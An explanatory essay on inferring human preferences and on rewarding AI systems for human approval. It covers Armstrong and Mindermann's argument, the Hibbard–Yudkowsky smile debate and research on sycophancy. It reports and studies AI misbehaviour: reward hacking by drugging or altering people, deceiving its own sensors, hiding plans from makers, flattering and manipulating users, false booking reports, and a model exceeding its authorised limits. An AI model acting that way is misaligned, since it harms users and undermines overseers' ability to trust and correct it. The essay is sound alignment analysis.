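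However, these robots lose the probabilities. The model passes only one interpretation of what the person wants to the part of the robot that moves the arm, with no indication of whether that interpretation was obvious or a close call. The robot therefore couldn't choose a door that suits two likely wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest keeping both advantages by having a language model propose what the speaker might have meant and using Bayes' rule to weight each proposal.

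## Whether behaviour can settle what a person wants

When a woman shakes her head at a robot on its way to the phone, the robot infers that she wants it to deal with the pan instead, because it assumes that people usually act to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if the robot dropped this assumption and relied on her behaviour alone, it could not learn both what she wants and how well she pursues it, however long it watched her.

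### Two explanations of one head-shake

In the earlier calculation, β was 1 and shaking her head had a value of 2 for a woman who wanted the pan attended to, so she shook her head with a probability of 88%.

A woman who reliably picks the worse option would have a β of −1. If she wants the phone answered, shaking her head is worth −2. The formula multiplies −1 by −2, which gives 2 again, so she also shakes her head with a probability of 88%.

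| Probability that she shakes her head | β = 1 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the pan seen to | 88% | 12% |
| She wants the phone answered | 12% | 88% |

If the robot starts by giving all four combinations the same probability, the pan stays at 50% after the head-shake and would stay there after ten more. Watching her do other things wouldn't help either, because the formula uses only the product of β and the reward, which stays the same when both change sign.

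A prior can break the tie. If the robot starts out 95% sure that β is 1, one head-shake raises the probability that she wants the pan from 50% to 84%. Further head-shakes bring it closer to 95% but never above. The remaining 5% comes from the robot's doubt about how she acts on her wishes, which nothing she does can reduce.

### The argument

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem isn't peculiar to this formula. Their argument has roughly five premises:

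1. What a person does depends on her reward function and on her *planner*, their term for whatever turns her wishes into actions, including her skills, mistakes and biases.
2. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.
3. So even a robot that could predict everything she would ever do couldn't tell from this which reward function is hers.
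4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the simplest are absurd, and a sensible one is about as simple as its exact opposite.
5. The robot has nothing else to go on.

If all five premises are true, the robot can't find out what she wants. The second is true because a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour whatever she wanted.

Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward function. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. That ambiguity is harmless, but here the robot might infer the opposite of what the person wants. Whatever it does, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

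The fourth premise is the surprising one, because scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest (a rule known as Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation. Three absurd explanations do very well by this measure:

- She wants nothing, and would behave as she does in any case.
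- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she always succeeds.
- At every moment she wants to avoid doing what she is doing, and she always fails.

Each of these explanations needs a program barely longer than one that only describes her behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, because it has to reproduce that behaviour. Putting a minus sign on both the wishes and the planner also turns a sensible explanation into its opposite, as in the table.

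These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation would have to specify the strength of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. The argument doesn't depend on this claim, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

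Economists face a related problem with people they assume to be rational. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour alone isn't enough to work out a person's rewards, her beliefs and how much she cares about the future. A woman who leaves a pan on the heat may not mind if it boils over, may think she has turned the hob off, or may not be thinking about the cleaning afterwards.

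### Assumptions that people share

People work out one another's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A robot could have them too if its designers built them in. This argument is compatible with the mathematics, because it gives the robot something to go on besides behaviour.

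Which assumptions to build into a robot remains an open question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle. Some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other answer.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest that many human biases may come from using limited time and attention sensibly. For example, acting from habit saves the effort of making a new plan. A robot that assumed biases arise this way would prefer explanations in which a person does fairly well with limited thought over the shortest explanations.

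This makes a β of −1 very unlikely, since finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best one and gains her nothing. The robot would still need to know how much effort she needs for different kinds of thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea that explains biases by the conditions in which humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply and pointed out that people's goals are not the same as what evolution favours.

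They also consider looking inside the person. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. She stays in, either because she is judging by the cards, expects to win and wants the money, or because she is judging by Bob's confidence, expects to lose and wants to flatter him. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could find out which by reading the code. A household robot can't read a person's brain this way, and even someone who could would have to know what each part of the brain activity represented.

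### Some wishes known in advance

The robot might also know some of a person's wishes before it starts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a player serving. Researchers can safely assume that the server wants to win, so they can use the server's choices to study what the server believes.

In the kitchen, the robot could assume that the woman doesn't want to burn her hands. Suppose it starts out treating β as equally likely to be 1 or −1, and then she puts on an oven glove before touching a hot tray. If wearing the glove is worth 2 to her and going without is worth 0, the robot becomes 88% sure that β is 1. When she later shakes her head, it becomes 79% sure, up from 50%, that she wants the pan dealt with.

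This reply also relies on more than her behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. The robot didn't learn from her behaviour that she dislikes burns, so somebody had to tell it. It must also assume that she pursues her other wishes as reliably as she protects her hands, but many people who handle hot trays carefully are careless with money.

### Learning people's biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to have software learn the planner along with the reward function. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks and still finishes late. Software that didn't know how badly people estimate the time a task will take might infer that the student wanted to miss the deadline.

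The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people navigating small mazes in which some squares were worth more than others. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some were over- or underconfident. Half of the 12 kinds also made random mistakes. The software inferred what each square was worth to the person, and the researchers checked how well the person would do on a route planned using those inferred values. The table gives averages for all 12 kinds.

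| What the software assumed or learned about the planner | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people always choose the best action | 67% |
| Assumed that people choose better actions more often, as in the formula with β | 80% |
| Learned it from mazes in which it knew the person's rewards | 90% |
| Learned it without known rewards, starting from the assumption that people choose well | 86% |
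| Learned it without known rewards or that starting assumption | 3% |

The software in the bottom row did almost as badly as the argument implies, but its mistake would have been hard to spot. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of a simulated person who always chose the best action, compared with 64% for the version that began by assuming people choose well. It predicted her behaviour better even though it had learned almost nothing about what she wanted.

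Learning from data therefore doesn't refute any of the five premises by itself. The successful versions worked because the researchers added an assumption, either that people choose fairly well or that some rewards are known. The researchers also assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. Learning also reduced performance, because a neural network plans imprecisely. The tests used only simulated people. For one who always chose the best action, the learning methods achieved about 87% of the maximum reward, compared with 98% for software with an exact model of her.

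Newer work still depends on such assumptions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both what language models prefer in repeated games and what habits they have, such as repeating a choice or planning only one step ahead. The method uses Bayes' rule, but the researchers chose which habits to include and assumed in advance that these were independent of the preferences.

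*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) looks for hidden biases by intervening as well as watching. It tests people with techniques adapted from ones that corrupt the rewards a machine learns from. A robot could similarly give a person surprising results occasionally, to see whether she notices only the ones that confirm what she already thought. This would give the robot better evidence about how she learns, but it would be a strange response to a simple request for help.

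### The bet on human text

Some people hope that models trained on human writing already hold the right assumptions. People often write about what they wanted, what they did and what went wrong, so a model could learn that a man who leaves his keys in the fridge was probably distracted and doesn't want cold keys. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models may have a fair grasp of many of the concepts, such as helpfulness, that people use to judge things. If so, a robot with such a model can draw on much more than one person's behaviour.

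Writing is also behaviour. "I forgot about the pan" is evidence of forgetting only if people usually mean what they write. This is another assumption, but everybody makes it, and a robot couldn't understand instructions without it.

It is hard to know whose assumptions a language model has learned. If cultures differ about which choices are mistakes, the model's judgements may reflect the views of whoever wrote most of its training text. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubted that language models could reason reliably about people on their own, and wanted to build the language models' knowledge into more structured models of human thought. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so this doubt may be out of date.

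Later training can also undo some of what a model has learned from text. Developers usually train language models further on people's ratings of their answers. *From Observation to Intervention* points out that the standard methods treat the person as if she knew everything, even though she may be mistaken, and that models learn to please her by repeating her assumptions. A model may therefore be able to explain a common human error in detail and still agree with someone who makes it.

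### What a wrong assumption costs

The damage depends on the kind of mistake. If the robot is wrong about the size of β, its confidence that the woman wants the pan seen to will be too high or too low, but it will still rate this as more likely than her wanting the phone answered. If it is wrong about the sign, it will assign an 88% probability to her wanting the phone answered. Skalse and Abate have studied such mistakes mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

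Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people to measure how wrong a robot's inferences are when it assumes that people make only random mistakes. They couldn't use real people because nobody knows a real person's reward function, and asking her would require assumptions about how well she can report it. They gave each simulated person one bias, such as optimism, short-sightedness or an exaggerated fear of losses, and calculated what the robot would infer from her behaviour.

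The results were often so bad that the robot would have done better to ignore her behaviour and keep its prior. In one example, a short-sighted person can see only the nearer of two rewards and walks towards it. The robot assumes that she has considered both, so it infers that the nearer one is worth at least nearly as much as the other. In many cases the robot did much better if it knew which kind of bias she had, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

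Chan and colleagues also found that an irrational person can be easier to learn from than a rational one. They simulated a driver who had to merge into traffic, with four possible reward functions that differed in how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much she cared about speed, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The robot typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25% when the driver planned seven steps ahead, the same as guessing, compared with 44% when she planned five and 50% when she planned three.

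Similarly, a cook who plans perfectly may turn the hob down and then answer the phone whether the cooking or the call matters more to her, so the robot can't tell which does. If she instead rushes to whatever is bothering her most, the robot can see what that is.

Random mistakes can be informative too. If someone always picks the better of two options, the robot can tell only which one she prefers. If she picks it 88% of the time, and the robot knows that β is 1, it can calculate that the option is worth 2 more to her than the other, because her choices become less consistent as the difference shrinks.

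In simulations with randomly generated environments, every bias except the fear of losses, at some strength, made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, provided that the robot had the right model and saw enough of it. Those conditions are hard to meet, and Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but this would be unwise for driving.

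A person's biases may also affect some of her answers but not others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that set β for a whole situation. If a question misleads most people, such a method gives every answer to it less weight, including answers from people who weren't misled.

### Whether there is a settled wish to find

All of these replies assume that the woman has a reward function, even if the robot can't discover it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this assumption. They oppose a view they call *preferentist*, which holds that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, that a reward function or something like it can represent these preferences, and that a machine is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences.

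One problem is that a person's wishes can conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. If she did think them equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a free plane ticket, would make her prefer it. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or both score the same.

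The same thing can happen at home. Suppose the woman's brother calls, needing to talk, on the one evening she has promised herself without calls, and she hesitates. A robot using the choice formula would interpret her hesitation as a sign that answering and not answering are worth nearly the same to her. It could then just as well decide by tossing a coin, but she would probably want to make that decision herself.

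Another problem is that people often form a preference only when they have to choose. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account, a person judges the options by each of her values, weighs these judgements against one another as far as she can, and then decides. A robot that learns only the decision will lack the information it needs to act when circumstances change. Two women may both want the lid on the pan, one to save gas and the other to keep steam off the window. If someone opens the window, the second woman may no longer care about the lid.

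The way someone asks a question can also affect the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction helps create people's preferences as well as reveal them, so a machine that fits what someone wants at one moment may misrepresent her longer-term values. If she says yes when a robot asks "Shall I shut the window?", the question may have given her the idea.

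Finally, the robot may change what she wants. Suppose she would give a home-cooked dinner 8 points and a ready meal 4. After the robot has served ready meals for a year, she would give them 9 and home cooking 5. The robot should help her cook if it goes by her present wishes, but start heating ready meals now if it goes by the wishes she would have in a year. A robot designed to get the highest score from her has an incentive to change her tastes, because she would then give a ready meal 9 points, more than she now gives any dinner.

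*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what a machine should aim for when it can influence what a person wants. Each can either allow undesirable influence or make the machine too cautious to be practical. Armstrong and Mindermann find a problem even when a person's wishes stay the same. If she doesn't pursue them perfectly, a robot designed only to satisfy them can do so better by taking over her decisions.

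Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a machine should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects would have to agree on. A household robot would follow the standards of a good assistant. It would admit when it was unsure what its user wanted, leave hard choices to her, let her values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people for her. This is narrower than Gabriel's proposal to align machines with moral values, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think is too abstract to put into practice.

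Others have made similar criticisms since. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that the usual ways of training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) questions the assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values.

### Keeping preferences as the target

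One defence is to aim for informed preferences, one of the six targets on Gabriel's list. If the woman stops drinking coffee in the evening because she has learned that it keeps her awake, she wanted to sleep well all along, and the robot can act on that wish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this when people change their minds because they have learned something. They don't think it works when people's values change, or when people have come to want little because they never had much.

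Cameron Pattison of Vanderbilt University defends preference-based alignment more directly. Critics complain that it has no fixed principles, settles conflicts case by case and never stops updating. Pattison sees these as strengths in a complicated world where people disagree about values, because a method can measurably reduce obvious harms without anyone first describing the ideal outcome.

That is a reasonable defence of a robot that splashes boiling water, gets complaints and learns to be careful. It is less convincing if the robot can influence the complaints. *Constructive Alignment* points out that if the only aim is to satisfy the preferences people express, nothing distinguishes a machine that respects those preferences from one that has shaped what people want.

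The two sides differ little on small jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward function can be good enough for a limited task such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh price against quality. They also think a good assistant still has to learn what each person prefers. Both sides would have the robot take the pan off the heat. They would disagree about a robot that chooses a woman's food and entertainment for ten years, because by then it will have helped to form many of her wishes.

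## Human expressions of happiness as a machine's goal

A robot that shapes a woman's wishes over ten years is more worrying if it is rewarded for making her look pleased. EMPATHIC, the taxi experiment, used a viewer's expression only as evidence of what the viewer wanted. A designer could instead reward a machine for the expression itself, such as a smile. Any way the machine had of producing smiles would then earn the reward, whether or not the person got what they wanted. The sketching program that learned to make people smile was rewarded this way, but it could affect people only by showing them more drawings.

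### Hibbard's proposal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed such a goal for machines far more intelligent than people. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, starts from Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. He thinks laws can't control such a machine because they are always ambiguous, and he worries about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Since a machine that learns needs some set of values to reinforce its behaviour, he would rather choose the right values. His plan has two steps:

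1. Engineers build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They hard-wire the result into more complex machines as "innate emotional values". People's happiness then reinforces what the machine does, and their unhappiness discourages it.

The machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and would treat these predictions as values too.

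Hibbard adds that the machine shouldn't simply maximise average happiness, because it might then let unhappy people die. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1, the average is 6, and without the third person it rises to 8.5. He says the machine should instead act like a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He also warns against a machine that wants human company, since some people prefer to be alone. It could instead value people's desire for its company, so that it would try to be good company without forcing itself on anyone. Finally, he says it should have no values that serve its own interest.

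In Hibbard's plan, the simple machines learn about happiness only in the first step, and whatever they have learned by then becomes the goal. Value learning as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it is different, because the robot stays unsure what the person wants and treats her behaviour as a clue.

### What counts as a smile

Eliezer Yudkowsky was already arguing with Hibbard in a mailing list message from December 2002. *Magical Categories*, his 2008 essay, contains his fullest criticism and makes three objections that are easy to confuse with one another.

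One problem with making smiles a machine's goal is that examples don't determine what counts as a smile in unfamiliar cases. Suppose engineers label some photographs of smiles as positive and photographs of frowns, cats and boats as negative. Years later, the machine has become far more capable and can build things out of single molecules, including tiny smiley faces. The labels fit both a rule that counts these as smiles and a rule that doesn't, so which rule the machine has learned depends on how it generalises. If it has learned the first, it could earn an enormous reward by filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

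Labeled examples can leave many possible rules for telling smiles from non-smiles. A black-and-white image two pixels wide and two pixels high can take only 16 forms, but there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those forms into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels ten of the 16 forms, 2⁶, or 64, of those ways still agree with every label. Yudkowsky's example is an image with 65,536 pixels, which allows far more possible rules. A learning program has to favor some rules over others before it sees any data, and the rules it favors may not match what the people who chose the labels had in mind.

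Yudkowsky thinks people reject the molecular smiley at once because they know it isn't what they want. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. New technology can also raise questions that older examples don't cover. He mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was the subject of a long dispute. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off life support was murder, because nobody there was on it.

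Yudkowsky illustrates the general problem with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to find camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance. The tanks had all been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admits that he never found an original source for the story and that it may not be true, so it serves only as an illustration. The measured results for mime are better evidence, since the models often relied on the background instead of the movement.

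### What a perfect detector would reward

Yudkowsky's second objection would stand even if the engineers solved the first problem and the machine counted as smiles exactly the expressions that Hibbard would. A powerful machine could still fix people's faces in a permanent smile and then manufacture copies. In a May 2003 exchange, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in his answer, Yudkowsky had also raised the possibility of a drug that causes euphoria.

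The third is that nobody would notice the flaw in time. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. The kitchen example shows why, again with invented numbers.

| What the robot might do | Chance that she smiles | How much she wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Let the pan boil over | 5% | −10 |
| Lift the pan off the heat cleanly | 60% | 10 |
| Put a drug in her tea that makes her smile | 99% | −100 |

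A robot that can't obtain drugs will lift the pan whether its goal is to make her smile or to do what she wants. Its makers could test it in the same kitchen for years without finding out which goal it has, because both goals lead to the same action until the robot has another option. Once it can obtain a drug that makes her smile, a robot with the first goal will give it to her.

### Brilliant and obtuse

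Hibbard thought Yudkowsky was attacking a badly built version of his idea. In an email on 5 June, Hibbard (2006) replied to a draft of a book chapter in which Yudkowsky had used the smiley faces. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will be feasible to build a system that recognizes faces, voices and body language more accurately than any person, and that such a system wouldn't be fooled by molecular smileys. He also complained that he had never proposed using the kind of neural network in the tank story.

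In his public answer, *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) says that Yudkowsky contradicts himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence could easily tell the two apart, just as anyone can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels, so this reply is fair only to people who think the machine would confuse them. He is concerned with whether both fall into the group that earns a reward. In an email on 6 June, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that people imagine handing the machine its code to review and return if something is wrong. But the machine *is* the code, so there is no separate reviewer to notice the mistake.

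Hibbard gave his best answer in an email nine days later. Hibbard (2006) argues that people broadly agree about how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as they do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. He accepts Yudkowsky's suggestion to speak of classifying as humans do rather than recognising as accurately as humans do. Nearly everybody agrees that a molecular smiley isn't a human being, so a machine trained on that agreement would not classify it as one.

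That answers much of the first objection, provided that the machine keeps learning from people as it becomes more capable. It doesn't answer the second, because a machine that recognized human smiles perfectly would correctly detect that the drugged woman was smiling and would collect its reward.

Hibbard had also tried to answer this objection in 2003. He wrote that an intelligent machine would connect happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and would try to promote happiness in the long term. He compared it to a baby, whose simple liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich love for its mother. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice made him happy, but that he had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. However, he loves his wife as well as the sound. The comparison can't settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky,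 which is about whether a machine that started with only the sound would come to care about the wife.

Others have sided with Hibbard. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) suggests that the machine could contain code that checks its plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already objected that a machine might find it easier to rewire the programmers' brains until they said yes. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. He also thinks an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, so when its makers protested, it would suspect an error and, he predicts, make itself safer.

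The question about checking is a good one, because a rule that the machine must ask before acting differs from a goal of hearing "yes". A machine rewarded only for hearing "yes" gets the same score whether it asks before or after it acts. Loosemore's prediction about self-correction is weaker. A machine that knows it makes mistakes has a reason to recheck whether a plan will produce smiles, but no reason to pursue something other than smiles unless it already aims to do what its makers meant.

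### What Hibbard changed and what he conceded

Hibbard revised the proposal in 2004 and quoted the new version in an email of 5 June 2006. It has two learning processes. One learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgements. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the first process currently defines it, so the machine would keep learning what happiness looks like. Ten days later Hibbard said he repudiated the hard-wired recognition in his 2001 article, although he still wasn't sure that it would inevitably lead to disaster.

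Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two versions. *Magical Categories* argues that, under the revision, the machine would mass-produce things that resemble, by its own standards, a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. This is a little unfair to the revision, which fixes one fault by letting people keep correcting the machine about cases nobody had foreseen. But their agreement is another visible sign, and the machine can produce it without doing what they want.

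Six years later Hibbard accepted a version of the second objection. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) says that the machine would increase its reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He applies this to the versions he published in 2001, 2004 and 2008, and credits the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey. He still calls the argument about smiley faces a mistake, but says it is now moot because he has admitted the real error.

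His technical papers from this period describe two ways a machine can cheat. In the simpler one, it deceives itself, for example by holding a photograph of a smiling woman in front of its own camera. The researchers Ring and Orseau had argued that many machines would do this if they could. Suppose the robot can earn an average reward of 0.7 by pleasing the woman, or the maximum of 1 with the photograph, and is 90% sure that the trick will work. It will use the photograph, because that is worth at least 0.9 even if it expects no reward when the trick fails. Being honest is worth at most 0.7 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.73, even if the robot expects the full reward whenever the trick wouldn't have worked.

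*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes that the machine should score the state of the world according to its best model, rather than what its sensors show. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about how they are, so a film of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him. In the same way, a robot that knows it is holding a photograph gains nothing from it. Hibbard shows this with two examples but doesn't prove it in general. The proposal also doesn't solve the drugged tea problem, because the woman really would be smiling.

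The other way to cheat is to change the person. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first published in 2014, repeats that his 2001 proposal "may cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". His remedy is to have people judge the future by the values they hold before the machine has had a chance to change them:

score of a future = average, over everyone, of the value that each person as she is now would give it

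The machine learns a detailed model of each person, shows this simulated person a possible future and asks them to rate it from 0 to 1. In the kitchen example, it would show a simulation of the woman as she is today a future in which she is drugged and smiling. She would presumably rate that future near 0, however content the drugged woman said she was. The machine averages the ratings over a fixed list of people, and anyone who is dead when it asks for a rating counts as 0. This deals with the danger that Hibbard saw in averages in 2001.

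Hibbard's remedy directly addresses the fault he admitted, but it relies heavily on the machine's model of each person and its display of the future. A future that looked pleasant to a simulated visitor for a few minutes might score well and still be bad to live in. Hibbard doesn't offer the book as the final answer.

### Knowing what people mean and caring about it

By 2006 Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would know the difference between a molecular smiley and a smile, but they disagreed about whether that knowledge would affect what it did. A machine can understand what people mean, in the sense that it can predict what they would say about any case, without being motivated to choose actions because people would want them.

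People can understand a purpose without adopting it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, give the example of contraception in a 2017 research agenda. Natural selection made sex pleasurable because sex leads to children. People who learn this don't conclude that contraceptives are wrong, since they wanted the pleasure and not the evolutionary result. A robot with the goal of producing smiles could likewise learn that its makers meant smiles only as a sign of happiness, and still pursue smiles. It might even use this knowledge to hide its plans from them.

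The distinction also helps identify the right remedy. If a robot drugs the tea because it wrongly predicts that the woman would like that, it needs better information about her. If it correctly predicts that she would hate it and drugs the tea anyway, better information about her will only make it more effective at getting her to smile.

### Does a language model's grasp of values help?

When Hibbard and Yudkowsky were writing, no machine could discuss what people value. Language models now can, and this started a new round of the argument. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, says that MIRI's researchers should think alignment easier than they once did. Many readers took him to mean that MIRI had expected AI never to understand human values. He explicitly denies this. His argument has roughly four steps:

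1. MIRI's researchers described two difficulties. One was to write down a function that says how good any outcome is, about as reliably as an ordinary person could. The other was to make a machine care about maximising that function.
2. A function of this kind is more than understanding hidden inside a machine, because people have to be able to consult it. A machine that only understood values might lie about them or stay silent.
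3. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, usually gives sensible answers to moral questions and usually does what people intend instead of what they literally say.
4. So the first difficulty is smaller than MIRI made it sound, even if the second remains.

For the first step, Barnett points to a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, also of MIRI. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI. Barnett doesn't expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at such a task. He also quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who concedes that neither of them expected AI to become this good with language so early.

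Yudkowsky replied, much as he did in a note he later added to his essay on wishes, that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thought it would be hard to get so much information into its preferences. Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise, and that his point was about having a function that people could consult.

Other commenters asked whether the two disagreed about anything substantive. One suggested that the information needed might now be very short, since a program could tell a machine to ask GPT what is good. Another replied that a program could just as briefly tell the machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this would solve the problem. Defenders of the idea answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, while a language model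 can be part of the machine and follow its reasoning as it goes.

Another disagreement was whether the distinction applies to present systems. One commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Vojta Kovarik accepted that current language models care about people's preferences, but thought the real question was whether powerful systems would do so robustly. They would have to care about nothing else, have learned more than to maximise approval, and still behave well when they pursued goals much harder. He would change his mind if, for example, developers could build models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without using separate filters.

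Barnett seems right about what has become easier. Hibbard's engineers could now replace the smile recogniser with a language model that assesses whether an outcome is good for people. The model would very probably not classify a galaxy full of molecular smileys as human happiness, although this case is no longer much of a test because the model's training data probably includes Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky's first objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2008, at least for cases that people can describe.

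But a machine rewarded according to the language model's judgment would be rewarded for finding plans that the model wrongly approved of. The model may be right about almost everything people ask it and still be wrong about a rare plan that another machine has picked out because it scores so well. Barnett leaves open how to make a machine care about the right thing, so his argument doesn't remove this danger, and he doesn't say it does.

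### What happens when approval is the reward

Developers already reward language models for visible signs of approval, usually ratings rather than smiles. This often leads the models to flatter users, which researchers call *sycophancy*.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

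The update had done well in tests before its release. The small group of users who tried it liked it, as would be expected if it had learned to be likeable. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. This is a mild form of Yudkowsky's third objection, because the developers relied on a measure close to the one that had caused the problem.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated these answers as better and trusted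 the model more. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward answers that made people less willing to settle their quarrels.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing Hibbard's idea. They trained language models on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, for example by telling a user that a booking had gone through when it had failed. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Extra safety training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

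These models could tell the two groups of users apart and treated them differently, so they were using what they understood about people to get approval, rather than generally failing to understand people. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had set out to see whether this would happen. None of these results is nearly as extreme as a galaxy of smiley faces. OpenAI noticed its mistake within days and could undo it, and its other rewards usually limited flattery. The evidence supports Yudkowsky's second objection on a small scale, for systems that could do little more than talk.

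### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

The public record doesn't show whether the model misunderstood what people wanted or understood and did something else, because it describes what the model did and not why. Suppose a household robot has permission to work only in the kitchen, and its owner finds it in her study with a towel. It may have treated fetching a towel as part of the job, or it may have lost track of the limit halfway through. It may also have recognized that it wasn't allowed in the study and gone in anyway, because it was rewarded for a dry floor.

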